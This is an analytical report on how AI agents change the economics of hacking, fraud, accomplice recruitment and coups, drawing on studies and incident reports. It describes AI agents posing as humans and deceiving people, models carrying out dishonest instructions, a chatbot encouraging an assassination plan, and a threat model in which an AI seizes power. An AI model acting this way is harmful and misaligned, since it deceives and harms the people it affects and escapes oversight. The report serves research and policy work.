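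Much of the strongest evidence for automated intrusion dates from after July. The Hacker News reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise in AI-assisted cyber attacks" since September. The Swiss agency found that the number of AI attack tools openly available online had almost doubled since October. The spread of these tools weakens one of the forum study's main arguments, which was that if agents were really useful for hacking, somebody would be selling or sharing ready-made tools for it (Hughes, Collier and Thomas).

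It is less clear that the finding about beginners is out of date. In Anthropic's cases, the hotel-site attackers had committed intrusions before, and the Russian spies were professionals. The two undergraduates were studying computing, and one had interned at a security company. The French activist and the $50 hacker may have been less experienced, but neither has been shown to be a novice. An agent can save an intruder from having to understand each victim's systems, as happened with the ShinyHunters affiliates, but that is different from enabling someone who has never broken into anything to start.

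The two studies also looked at different people. A beginner who asked Claude a few questions and gave up would have left too little activity to be among the 832 accounts, but might well have complained on a forum. Leaving out people who failed makes skill look less important than it is. The forums, in turn, leave out many professional criminals and state groups, who have little reason to discuss their methods where anyone can read them.

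When Hughes, Collier and Thomas used an AI model to pick out the discussions most relevant to their subject, programming with AI looked far more common than it did in their random samples. The cases that security companies publish are selected in a similar way, and the companies also have a commercial interest in making a threat look large.

### Entry, repetition and reach

No source has counted how many people began hacking because agents made it easier, so the evidence that more people have taken it up is weak. Britain reported a rise in attacks, but one person with agents can carry out many attacks. If the $50 hacker's attempts were recorded as separate incidents, that one person would add more than 1,200 attacks to the statistics.

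There are some signs that more people are attempting intrusions. On 21 October 2026, developers fixed two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. Within days, hundreds of programs appeared that supposedly exploited the flaws. Most did not work and were probably AI-generated, according to Otto. Some may have come from security researchers or people seeking attention. But if would-be intruders made many of them, that would fit what the forums suggest, which is that AI encourages attempts by people who can't complete them, and attempts would have risen more than successful crime.

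There is much stronger evidence that agents let attackers repeat attacks more often. One person attacked more than 1,200 websites in about a month, and a small group attacked about 30 AI companies in four days by repeating an approach that had worked once. Italy's computer security response team has also seen agents break into many systems within a few hours. The size of the increase is uncertain because criminals could already automate simple attacks. It is probably largest for intrusions that used to need a person's attention at every step, as in the espionage campaign, and smallest for those that an ordinary program could already repeat thousands of times.

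Harm does not grow in proportion to the number of break-ins. If a criminal has access to 100 shops and making money from each one takes a day's work, most will go unused for months. An espionage service with plenty of analysts could use a larger share of what its AI agents collect.

Agents make attacks cheap enough that small targets are worth attacking. NorForge concluded that smaller online shops had become financially worthwhile targets for the first time. Anthropic similarly expects lower costs to attract intruders to previously marginal targets, while the possible payoff from each stays much the same.

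The evidence that agents let people attack harder targets is more mixed. The activist's 14 breaches and the Chinese-speaking team's research both suggest that they do. In one month, that team's agents found more than a dozen possible flaws that the equipment's makers didn't know about, which used to require scarce specialists. Google provides one of the few figures that can be compared with earlier ones. It counted an average of eight such flaws in use by attackers per month in 2025, 11 per month earlier in 2026, and 22 in August 2026. AI probably contributed to the increase, but Google's count doesn't separate flaws found by agents from those found by people, and August may have been an unusual month.

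Most of the reported break-ins did not depend on discoveries of this kind. The British agency attributes the recent wave to familiar weaknesses, such as missing passwords and badly configured systems, and none of Anthropic's cases required a technique that was wholly new to defenders. Agents mostly found and used existing openings faster, before anyone closed them. That can let a lone activist break into more organisations, since one with a neglected weakness may be safe only until somebody has time to look for it. State groups already had people to look, so they mainly gain the ability to attack more organisations at once.

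## Fraud: automating conversation and the choice of victims

Unlike hacking software, fraud requires persuading people, which can take weeks of conversation and usually earns nothing. Criminals automated the first contact long ago, because sending a million emails costs little more than sending a thousand. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of targets adds very little to its cost. Phishing, which uses deceptive messages to get people to open a harmful link or hand over a password, is scalable when everyone gets the same message, but not when the sender researches each recipient. The email offering a share of a West African fortune starts as a mass mailing, but everyone who answers it then needs individual attention.

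This need for attention protects people who would be easy to deceive. Florêncio and Herley (2011) argued in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* that most internet users appear to come to no harm each year because a large-scale attack has to make a profit on average. The name of someone's dog may occasionally get a fraudster into their bank account, but finding out a million dogs' names costs far more than the information is worth. Fraudsters who spend effort on each target therefore have to choose people worth more than average, as Herley argued in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*. Agents weaken this protection because they can research the targets and talk to them.

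### The cost of talking to the wrong person

Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, worked out when a group of people is worth approaching. Let *d* be the share of the group who would pay, *C* the cost of a conversation, and *G* the fraudster's net gain from someone who pays. Approaching the whole group is profitable if:

*d* > *C* / (*G* + *C*)

A victim pays *G* + *C* in total, because *G* is what remains after the cost of the conversation. For the fraud to profit, the share of people who pay, multiplied by the amount each pays, must therefore exceed the cost per conversation. If each victim pays $2,000 and a conversation takes $50 of somebody's time, one person in 40 must pay for the fraudster to break even. If an agent can hold the conversation for $0.50, one in 4,000 is enough.

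Some work, such as arranging the final payment, is needed only for victims who are about to pay. It reduces the gain from each victim but doesn't add to the cost of every conversation. A fraudster who automates the conversations can leave this work to human workers and still profit from groups that weren't worth targeting before.

In practice, fraudsters try to pick out the most likely victims. Herley treats this as imperfect sorting, like a medical test. Approaching more of the people who would pay also means approaching more who wouldn't, and the fraudster should stop when the extra failures cost more than the extra victims bring in. The table applies this model to an invented population of a million people, where each victim brings in $2,000. It assumes that a fraudster comparing one person who would pay with one who wouldn't can tell which is which 90% of the time.

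| Share who would pay | Cost per conversation | People approached | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $50 | 3,700 | 189 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $0.50 | 444,000 | 953 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $50 | 38 | 1.6 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $0.50 | 79,000 | 66 |

If one person in 1,000 would pay, cutting the cost by 99% leads to 120 times as many conversations but only five times as many victims. The fraudster was already talking to the best prospects, so most of the new conversations are with people who never pay. If only one in 10,000 would pay, the fraud is barely worth attempting with human labour, and using an agent leads to about 42 times as many victims. Agents therefore add proportionally more victims to frauds that few people fall for. These figures assume that an agent persuades as well as a person does and that only cost limits the number of conversations, so they probably overstate the increase.

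Automating conversation may also make frauds more believable. In one online catalogue of scam emails, Herley found that 51% mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned other West African countries, although many people already associated such stories with fraud. He suggested that an absurd story puts off people who would reply and later see through it, so the fraudster doesn't waste time on them. A more plausible email would attract more victims but make less profit. If an agent does the talking, wasted conversations hardly matter, so the plausible email becomes the better choice for the fraudster and people lose a useful warning sign.

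Beginners benefit too, because they are less likely to run out of money before finding a victim. In another of Herley's examples, a fraudster with $10,000 spends $20 on each attempt, and one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. The money pays for 500 attempts, and there is about a 60% chance that all of them fail. At $0.20 each, the same money would pay for 50,000 attempts and find 50 victims on average.

### Inside the scam compounds

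*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on how much of a fraudster's work is conversation. It studies romance-baiting, in which a fraudster befriends or courts a stranger online for weeks or months and then persuades them to invest in a fake cryptocurrency platform. Criminal groups run many of these frauds from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia, often with trafficked workers.

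Between 2022 and 2025, the researchers interviewed 145 insiders and five victims. The insiders included 115 low-level workers, most of them trafficking survivors, and 30 people in other roles, such as team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. In one division in Myanmar, 87% of the roughly 300 staff found targets and built their trust, mostly by following scripts. The other 13% managed the operation, laundered money, ran the technology and took over when a victim was ready to invest. The staffing figures come only from this division, and other operations may split the work differently.

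If agents took over all the scripted conversation and everyone in the division could do the remaining work, the same staff could handle nearly eight times as many victims (1 ÷ 0.13). The real increase would be smaller because, according to insiders, only the most skilled people handled the final stage, since a mistake there could waste weeks of preparation. A compound that automated its conversations might therefore find it easier to cut staff than to target more victims.

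All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work to polish messages, translate them and draft replies from the chat history. Some groups were testing whether one worker could use AI to hold several conversations at once, but nobody reported handing the whole trust-building stage to agents, so the $0.50 conversation was still hypothetical for these groups. Insiders said that trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for a model, although these workers can leak information or refuse to cooperate.

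### The seven-day trial

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether an agent could win people's trust. They analysed results from 22 volunteers, mostly from a university community. Each volunteer exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each, and believed both were human. One partner was an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which delayed its replies, made small typing errors and denied being an AI. The other was a person from the university who had six hours of training in fraudsters' tactics.

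On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The agent persuaded 46% of the volunteers (about ten people), and the human partners persuaded 18% (about four). Volunteers also rated the agent higher on a combined measure of trust (p = 0.007) and sent it 70–80% of their messages. Several described it as unusually attentive. When it forgot a volunteer's name or introduced itself twice, volunteers accepted its apology for being forgetful.

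With so few people, the gap in compliance could be due to chance. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 3% of the time if all four volunteers who complied with the human also complied with the agent, and about 18% of the time if none did. The requests were also for different apps, a puzzle app from the human and a productivity app from the agent, so some volunteers may have preferred one app to the other.

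The human partners were also weaker than real fraudsters. As the researchers acknowledge, the partners took part as part of their normal work, without the months of practice or the fear that drives workers in the compounds. So the trial doesn't show that agents outperform professional fraudsters, but an agent could be worth using even if it performed worse. One that persuaded a fifth as many people at a hundredth of the cost would bring in 20 times as much per dollar spent on conversation.

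The volunteers' compliance with a harmless request is weak evidence of how many people would hand over money. They had agreed to talk to both partners every day as part of a study, whereas most strangers can ignore an unexpected message. Real frauds of this kind also last much longer than a week. The trial does show that models from early 2025 could maintain a false identity for seven days and persuade some people to act on a request. Newer models can probably do this better.

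It is less clear how well the agent would deceive people who were already suspicious. When the researchers told the 22 volunteers that one of their partners was an AI, 20 correctly identified which one. The researchers attribute this to hindsight, since nearly all the volunteers who had voiced doubts during the week had decided that their partner was human. But the agent evidently left recognisable signs, which people expecting an AI might have noticed earlier.

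### Automated conversation in use

By April 2026, agents were holding such conversations with thousands of people. Anthropic found that a Chinese app studio was using Claude to run false profiles on more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. In two weeks, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people, and Claude handled roughly 2.36 million messages. If one worker could write 1,000 messages a day (an invented figure), matching that output would take about 170 people working every day.

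The studio still paid real people, roughly one for every three AI personas, to make video calls and follow users on social media so that the apps seemed authentic. Users bought credits to continue messaging, so the studio didn't need skilled staff to extract a large investment. Such small payments could rarely cover the cost of a human correspondent. This suggests that agents may first take over frauds that collect a little money from many people, and only later those that take someone's life savings.

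Anthropic gave no figure for what the users lost, and national statistics can't easily supply one. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) puts losses to romance fraud in Britain at about £106 million a year. But reports of AI misuse rarely identify the model involved, and many victims can't know whether a person or an agent wrote to them, so even a sharp rise in losses wouldn't show how much agents had contributed.

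### Personalised phishing

Phishing may need only one message, but tailoring it to the recipient takes research. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) collected 1,436 evaluations of AI-written phishing messages at four levels of personalisation. Participants said they would open the link in 36.9% of these evaluations. Each additional level raised the odds of that answer by an estimated 28%, so moving from the least to the most personal message roughly doubled the odds (1.28³ ≈ 2.1).

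People may behave differently with a real email. Mai and colleagues cite a test by Heiding and Lermen in which AI-written phishing emails deceived 11% of older volunteers. The two studies used different people and messages, so the gap between 37% and 11% doesn't measure how much more often people say they would click than actually do. The gap is still a reason not to treat 37% as a forecast of clicks.

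If personalising messages only doubles the response rate, it has rarely been worth a person's time, because a fraudster could get about as many extra responses by sending twice as many generic messages at almost no cost. Researching individuals therefore made sense mainly for wealthy or well-placed targets. An agent that does the research cheaply makes it worth tailoring messages to ordinary people too.

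In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated AI-written emails based on public social media data as more realistic and less suspicious than phishing emails from the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body. Among the AI-written emails, participants found the more personalised ones less suspicious. A person who had done the same research might have written equally convincing emails, so this comparison doesn't show that AI writes better than people. To measure the effect of automation, a trial would need to send AI-written and human-written messages to similar people, and record actual clicks and the cost of preparing each message.

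### More attempts and poorer victims

Fraudsters seem to gain more from an agent's labour than from a chatbot's advice. Mai and colleagues at the British AI Security Institute tested 14 models on romance scams, identity theft and impersonation of company executives. The models refused or gave only generic material in 88.5% of responses. The tests measured how useful the responses were, not how many hours of work a model could save. A scam compound that already has scripts and training needs little advice, but it employs hundreds of people to hold conversations.

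This suggests that agents will increase repetition by existing groups more than entry by newcomers, at least for elaborate frauds. Existing groups have tested scripts, fake investment platforms and ways of moving stolen money, which a newcomer with an agent would still need to acquire. Some of these are easy to get. A trafficking survivor told Gressel and colleagues that a copy of an investment website cost a little over $200. Entry could therefore rise substantially in simple frauds that end in a small payment, where weeks of conversation used to be most of the work.

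Agents may also change who becomes a victim. The compounds drop people who have little money, reply rarely or keep expressing doubts, because they aren't worth a worker's time. If one person in 40 pays, the compounds need $2,000 from each victim to break even when a conversation costs $50, but only $20 when it costs $0.50. At the lower cost, people with few savings and sceptical people who need months of persuasion become worth pursuing. Translation also widens the pool of possible victims. Insiders reported using ChatGPT to write to victims in languages including Arabic, Cantonese and Italian.

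The average loss would probably fall as fraudsters turned to poorer victims, but losses in dollars understate the harm to people with little money. Losing $200 may leave a poor household unable to pay its rent, while a richer one could lose $2,000 without much difficulty.

### Saturation

More fraudsters do not necessarily cause proportionally more harm, because they compete for the same victims. *A Profitless Endeavor*, by Herley and Florêncio, compares phishing to an overgrazed common pasture. Each phisher takes as much as possible from a limited pool of victims, until the average phisher earns no more than they could doing something else. Dark Reading's *Phishing A Low-Paying, Low-Skills Job* reports their estimate that the average phisher earns hundreds of dollars a year rather than thousands. Herley told the magazine that automation lowers the barrier to entry and therefore the return,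 because jobs that require little skill pay little.

New fraudsters add little harm once existing ones reach nearly everyone who would pay. Suppose 1,000 people would each fall for a fraud once and lose $2,000. If ten fraudsters find all of them, each fraudster takes an average of $200,000. If AI agents attract another 90 fraudsters, the average falls to $20,000, but total losses remain $2 million. Multiplying the new number of fraudsters by the old average would wrongly predict losses of $20 million.

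Frauds that rely on human labour may be far from that point. In the earlier example, a fraudster paying $50 per conversation reached only 189 of the 1,000 people who would have paid, so losses could still grow about fivefold. The pool of potential victims can also refill. Herley notes that people who have lost money to a scam may be more likely to fall for another that promises to recover it. Fraudsters can also invent new stories that nobody has learned to distrust.

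Mass frauds are easy to notice, so they alert defenders and rival criminals, as Herley points out. Wariness would reduce the number of potential victims, but it would protect people less when agents handle the conversations. In the example, if the share of people who would pay falls from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, a fraudster using human labour loses more than 99% of their victims, from 189 to fewer than two, while one using agents loses 93%, from 953 to 66.

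Wasting fraudsters' time also becomes less effective. Volunteers called scam-baiters pretend to be gullible so that a fraudster spends hours on someone who will never pay. If the fraudster uses an agent to hold the conversation, each decoy wastes $0.50 instead of $50. Defenders would need about 100 times as many decoys to impose the same cost, which is probably practical only if they use agents as decoys too.

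Fraud could nevertheless become labour-intensive again if more people ask for proof that they are talking to a human before they trust or pay a stranger. The dating-app studio paid people to appear on video because some users wanted such proof. Workers in the scam compounds routinely use face-swapping software for short verification calls. The software hides their faces, but they still have to spend time on the calls.

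## Accomplices, refusal and moral distance

A scam compound depends on hundreds of workers, any of whom may refuse an order or talk to outsiders. On a smaller scale, anyone who can't commit a crime alone must find people who are able and willing to help, pay them, and trust them to keep quiet. AI agents can replace some of these people.

### What each helper costs

Suppose a crime needs ten helpers, and each has a 5% chance of exposing it, for instance by boasting or by confessing after an arrest for something else. If these chances are independent, the crime has a 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, chance of staying secret. The table gives this chance for other values.

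| Helpers | 1% risk from each | 5% risk from each | 10% risk from each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 90% | 81% |
| 5 | 95% | 77% | 59% |
| 10 | 90% | 60% | 35% |
| 50 | 61% | 8% | 0.5% |

If agents did the work of eight of the ten helpers, the chance of keeping the plan secret would rise from 60% to 90%. The organiser would also keep more of the money. An equal split of $110,000 gives eleven people $10,000 each, but three people almost $37,000 each.

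Agents could also reduce the risk from the remaining helpers by shortening the time the plan takes. If each helper has a 5% chance of revealing the plan over a year, and the work takes only three months, there is an 88% chance that all ten helpers keep the secret.

The table covers only people who agreed to help. If one person in four agrees, the organiser has to approach about 40 people to recruit ten. If those who refuse are as likely to expose the plan as those who join, the chance that the plan stays secret falls to 13%. Organisers avoid much of this risk by asking friends, relatives or people with a criminal record. Members of such groups also tend to stay loyal or fall out together, so for the same average risk, complete secrecy is more likely than the table shows.

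Friends can also encourage a crime, and someone who works alone with an agent loses that encouragement unless the AI provides it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) recounts the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a companion chatbot in December 2021 that he intended to kill Queen Elizabeth II. The chatbot called this "very wise" and assured him that he could do it, whereas a friend might have called the police. Police later arrested him, armed, in the grounds of a royal residence. According to Krook, the judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason Chail went ahead. Chail was mentally ill and already had the plan, so the case doesn't show that a chatbot can create a motive.

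### What people ask for when they delegate

Handing a dishonest task to a machine may also make it feel less like one's own act. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this in a series of experiments in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Participants watched ten rolls of a die on a screen and reported each result, earning one cent per point reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents and someone who reported a six every time earned 60.

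Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others had a simple program report for them. They instructed it by writing a rule for what to report for each number, choosing one of three sets of example reports for it to learn from, or setting a seven-position dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| By themselves | 95% |
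| Through a program, with a rule for each number | About 75% |
| Through a program, by choosing example reports | About 50% |
| Through a program, by setting a goal on the dial | About 15% |

The results were much the same in a second study, in which participants could choose whether to delegate and about half did. Köbis and colleagues explain them by people's reluctance to see themselves as dishonest. Turning a dial towards profit lets someone have the program misreport rolls without writing an explicitly dishonest rule, such as "if the roll is a two, report a six".

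The figure for the dial probably exaggerates this effect. Only one of the seven positions counted as honest, so if everyone had chosen at random, about 14% would have counted as honest, almost exactly the share observed. Some of the supposed cheats may have just liked a middle setting. But random choice can't explain the whole result. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release on the study, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, reports that between a third and a half of those who cheated with the dial cheated as much as possible. That is at least 28% of everyone who used it, twice what chance would give. The main findings also held when the researchers analysed the numbers people reported instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

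The rule-writing result doesn't have this weakness, because a preference for middle options wouldn't lead anyone to write a false rule. The share of people who cheated rose from 5% to about 25%, even though they had to state the lie explicitly. The researchers had not expected this increase.

A further study is more relevant to AI agents because it used written instructions, which is how people usually direct them. In the study, 390 participants wrote instructions for both a human and a machine to report the die rolls. By the participants' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating. There was no clear evidence that participants requested more cheating from the machine than from the human (p = 0.12).

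The researchers then repeated the comparison with a tax task. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers and had to declare their income, knowing that 35% of the declared amount would go to the Red Cross. On average, they wanted a machine to declare 82.9% of their income and a human to declare 85.0%, a statistically significant but small difference. It mattered much more whether people could ask for a dishonest result without describing it.

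People also use other people in this way. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an earlier experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, in which participants choosing someone to share out money for them tended to pick whoever would give the least away. In the paper's own experiment, delegating to artificial agents made people more cooperative when a group faced a shared risk. The effect of delegation evidently depends on the situation. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Iyad Rahwan, who also worked on the die-roll study, still lists as an open question whether delegation makes people more or less honest.

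### Whether the agent carries out the request

Köbis and colleagues gave the written instructions to AI models and to human volunteers, who earned a bonus for doing what the writer wanted. Both followed honest instructions more than 96% of the time. They differed sharply when the writer asked them to cheat as much as possible. The press release gives these shares of fully dishonest instructions carried out:

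| Task | Human agents | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Die rolls | 42% | 93% |
| Tax | 26% | 61% |

The gap remained when the researchers swapped the instructions written for humans with those written for machines, so differences in wording don't explain it. Other models behaved similarly. On the die rolls, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of these requests and Llama 3.3 with 79%.

For a fixed number of dishonest requests, using GPT-4 instead of a person slightly more than doubled the number carried out in both tasks, without anyone becoming less honest. Vague instructions separately change how many dishonest requests people make. If both effects apply, they multiply. Suppose 100 people ask for full cheating on the die rolls and human agents carry out 42 of the requests. If a vaguer way of giving instructions doubled the requests to 200 (an invented figure) and GPT-4 carried out 93%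 of them, it would carry out 186, more than four times as many.

Vague instructions and compliant machines also need different remedies. A company can require users to state what they want done, which should reduce dishonest requests but won't stop people who are willing to state them. Training a model to refuse affects those people as well as users who would rather be vague, provided that the model recognises the request as dishonest.

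### From dice to serious crime

Participants could gain at most 25 cents by cheating on the dice, they risked no punishment, and the money came from a research budget. Köbis and colleagues point out that behaviour in this task predicts some misconduct outside the laboratory, including fare-dodging, misbehaviour at school and deceptive selling. These are minor offences, and the experiments did not test whether somebody who inflates a die roll through a program would also use one to rob a pensioner.

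Vague instructions probably matter less as crimes become more serious. A person can tell an agent to "maximize profit" and plausibly mean nothing worse than rounding up, but anyone who asks it to empty a stranger's bank account knows what they are asking for. The finding applies best to offences that resemble ordinary business. Köbis and colleagues give the example of rental software that was marketed as a way to raise prices at every opportunity and engaged in unlawful price-fixing.

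The experiments are relevant to people who normally obey the law, because the participants were ordinary Americans, much closer to Cornish and Clarke's mundane offenders than to professional criminals. Scruples deter such people more than effort does, but if delegating weakens those scruples, agents could still lead more of them to offend. They would most likely commit small offences, such as exaggerating an insurance claim, which can still add up to a large total.

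The compliance figures are a poor guide to how easily a criminal can recruit. The human agents were strangers working online for a small bonus, while a burglar looking for a driver asks someone who has driven for a burglary before. On the other hand, a helper in a real crime risks prison, and people presumably refuse to take part in a kidnapping much more often than they refuse to misreport a die roll. Both the human agents and GPT-4 complied less with the tax task, where cheating took money from a charity. If models, like people, refuse more as the harm grows, their advantage over human accomplices could persist, shrink or disappear, and two mild tasks aren't enough to tell which.

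### Refusal by models

The models in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024, and nobody had told them that cheating was forbidden. Köbis and colleagues tested whether the models would cheat less if given a general statement about fairness, a statement that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, or a flat ban on misreporting. They placed each message either in the model's background instructions or at the end of the user's request. GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating in all six cases. The other three models mostly kept cheating on the die rolls, except when the flat ban came at the end of the request. A company could add such a ban automatically, but it would have to write one for every kind of dishonesty it wanted to prevent.

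Refusal rates vary widely across more recent tests. The phone agents in *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* almost never refused, whereas the models that Mai and colleagues tested on fraud refused or gave only generic material in 88.5% of responses. That figure is an upper limit on refusals because it includes answers that were merely unhelpful.

The kind of request may explain much of this gap. Asking how to run a romance scam reveals the purpose, but running one consists largely of sending friendly messages that each look harmless. If this explanation is right, models refuse least where they replace the most labour. The two studies also used different models and scoring, so comparing them can't show how much of the gap comes from the difference between advice and execution.

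A refusal by a model is also less risky for the offender than a refusal by a person. Someone who turns down a part in a robbery knows about the robbery and could report it. A model usually just declines, and the offender can ask again, although the company running it may notice and ban the account. If a model refused a request 90% of the time, and each attempt were independent, 22 attempts would give a 90% chance of at least one success. If the offender instead approached 22 people, each with a 5% chance of exposing the plan, the chance of keeping it secret would be only 32%. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that has refused a request once will often keep refusing it. A high refusal rate can therefore be a strong barrier if the model refuses the same requests every time, but a weak one if repeating a request sometimes works.

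### Agents that hire people

Agents still need people for most physical work, and they can hire them. Krook describes how an agent with a user's card details or login could post jobs on freelance platforms such as Fiverr and Upwork, send the worker instructions and pay when the work is done. A newer site, RentAHuman, was made for agents to hire people. Jobs listed there have included taking photographs, attending meetings and, in February 2026, bringing a cold Pepsi to a man outside a club in Barcelona. Some users have called the site a scam, and it isn't clear how much real work people do through it.

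Krook argues that a criminal could use such workers in a crime without their knowledge. Each would receive one innocent-looking task, such as collecting a parcel, and only the user and the agent would have the whole plan. This scenario is hypothetical. The closest real case is the Chinese dating-app studio that paid people to make video calls on behalf of its AI personas, but the studio itself hired them.

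Hiring unwitting workers instead of accomplices may make a crime easier to complete but also easier to solve. Unwitting workers don't ask for a share of the proceeds, and they are unlikely to expose a plan they don't know about. If each of ten workers had a 1% chance of becoming suspicious and reporting the job, the plan would stay secret about 90% of the time, compared with about 60% for ten accomplices who each had a 5% chance of reporting it. After the crime, however, unwitting workers lack an accomplice's strong reason to stay silent. They can tell the police where the parcel went, and the platform may have records of the messages and the payment.

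The method also works only for tasks that look innocent on their own. A stranger will photograph a building for $20, but would realise that something was wrong if asked to threaten a witness. Criminals have long used unwitting helpers, whom the law calls "innocent agents" and generally doesn't hold guilty of the crime. AI agents add the ability to find, brief and pay dozens of such people without the offender spending time on each.

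To discourage this, Krook proposes making both users and hired workers strictly liable for commonly known risks, so they could be guilty without intending harm. Workers would then have a reason to ask what is in the parcel, which would restore some of the friction. Strict liability would also expose honest people to punishment for jobs they had no reason to suspect.

### Seizing power

The need for other people matters most for harms that no small group could carry out alone. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that this need is one of the main protections against anyone seizing a state. Even a dictator depends on soldiers to use force, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going. Someone planning a coup has to win over enough soldiers. Attempts are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions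 and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

That expectation makes a coup different from the crime with ten helpers, where each person decided independently. A soldier who thinks the others will refuse expects the plot to fail and has little reason to join, so it is hard to win the first supporters. The same reasoning can help a coup that appears to be winning, because soldiers then expect others to join.

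AI could remove the need for this support if it replaced the soldiers and officials. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, writing for the research organisation Forethought, describe three ways this might happen. A head of state might insist that military AI systems obey the head of state personally. The head of an AI company might secretly build loyalty to themselves into systems that the armed forces later adopt. Or a few people might have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, hacking or planning, and use it to build or capture a force of their own. A coup would not require automating a whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out of the way.

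All of these routes require AI that surpasses the best human experts in the relevant fields, and the first two also require armies or governments to give it control of important functions. The argument is therefore about a possible future and has little bearing on what an ordinary offender can do with an agent today.

Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, written for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, sets out several objections. AI may never become capable enough, or no developer may get far enough ahead of the others. Voters, courts, journalists and officials all stand to lose from a coup and may act in time to prevent one. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Hadshar for 80,000 Hours, also asked why checks and balances would not be enough and whether the argument assumes that AI will improve extremely rapidly. Checks and balances are a weaker answer than they seem, because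 they too depend on people who refuse unlawful orders. They would still help if they stopped a leader from replacing those people.

A plotter who replaces people with AI also has to trust the AI. In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that such a plotter would make it very easy for an AI system with its own goals to take power instead, because few humans would be left to control it. Hadshar accepts that this fear might deter some people. It would not deter a plotter who wrongly believed the system was loyal.

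History also suggests that human refusal is an unreliable protection. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of Cambodia's population between 1975 and 1979, and found the many people it needed to do it. Replacing soldiers with obedient machines would remove this check, but the added risk depends on how often soldiers would have refused, which nobody can measure well.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose rules that would preserve the need for cooperation in an automated army. Different officers could control different groups of weapons, or several people could have to approve any order to a large group of weapons. If five officers had to approve, and each had an even chance of refusing an unlawful order, all five would approve it only 3% of the time. If a leader had picked the officers for their loyalty and each was 90% likely to agree, the order would be approved 59% of the time.

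## Steps that still hold offenders back

Automating most of a crime does not necessarily increase the harm in proportion, because someone still has to do the rest. If a share *h* of the human work remains, one person can commit at most 1/*h* times as many crimes in the same number of hours, as in the estimates for the 2025 espionage campaign and the scam compound. Computer engineers use the same calculation, called Amdahl's law, to find how much faster a program can run when they speed up only part of it.

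When little human work is left, small changes in *h* have a large effect on the ceiling. Cutting the remaining work from 10% to 1% would raise the ceiling from 10 to 100.

Output rises less if it also depends on something that extra hours of work can't readily provide, such as other people's cooperation, a controlled material or the passage of time. Suppose a thief needs other people's bank accounts to collect the proceeds. The table shows by what factor the number of thefts could increase if those accounts could handle eight times as many as they do now, or only twice as many.

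| Human work remaining | Limit from labour alone | Accounts can handle 8 times as many | Accounts can handle twice as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 20% | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 10% | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| 1% | 100 | 8 | 2 |

In the last column, cutting the human work from 50% to 1% makes no difference, because the supply of accounts has become the limiting step. These limits apply to each offender, so total harm could rise further if more people took up the crime, though it would rise less if they had to compete for the same accounts.

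### Moving stolen money

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* identifies cashing out, administration and customer management as dull work that keeps many cybercrime businesses from growing. To cash out, a thief with somebody's banking password has to move the money somewhere the bank can't recover it.

American banking rules suggest that it is hard to steal money from a bank account with only a password. The federal Regulation E limits a consumer's loss from an unauthorised electronic transfer to $50 if they report it promptly, and many banks refund everything. *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) points out that if a password were enough to make an untraceable and irreversible transfer, any customer could send their savings to a secret account, report a theft and collect a refund. Since banks can afford to offer these refunds, such transfers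 must be difficult. In five thefts from American organisations that the paper lists, criminals took about $5 million in total, and banks blocked or reversed about $4 million of it.

Thieves use money mules, people who receive stolen money in their own accounts and pass it on, often because they believe they have a genuine job. The bank can reverse the payment to the mule, but not the mule's payment to the thief. In one example, a mule receives $9,000, keeps $900 as commission and forwards $8,100. When the bank takes back the $9,000, the mule has lost $8,100, the amount the thief gained.

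Florêncio and Herley (2010), in *Phishing and Money Mules*, argue that the bottleneck in this kind of fraud is recruiting mules rather than stealing passwords. Their later paper cites Cisco's estimate that there could be as many as 10,000 stolen credentials for each one the available mules could handle. A single network of infected computers collected 8,310 banking passwords in ten days, or about 303,000 a year. According to the journalist Brian Krebs, most mules handle only one transfer, worth slightly less than $10,000. Emptying the account behind every password from that one network would therefore take about 300,000 mules a year.

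If mules are this scarce, agents that steal ten times as many passwords would add little to the total loss. Thieves could choose from more accounts and might send each mule a larger sum, but there is little room to increase that sum when a mule already receives nearly $10,000.

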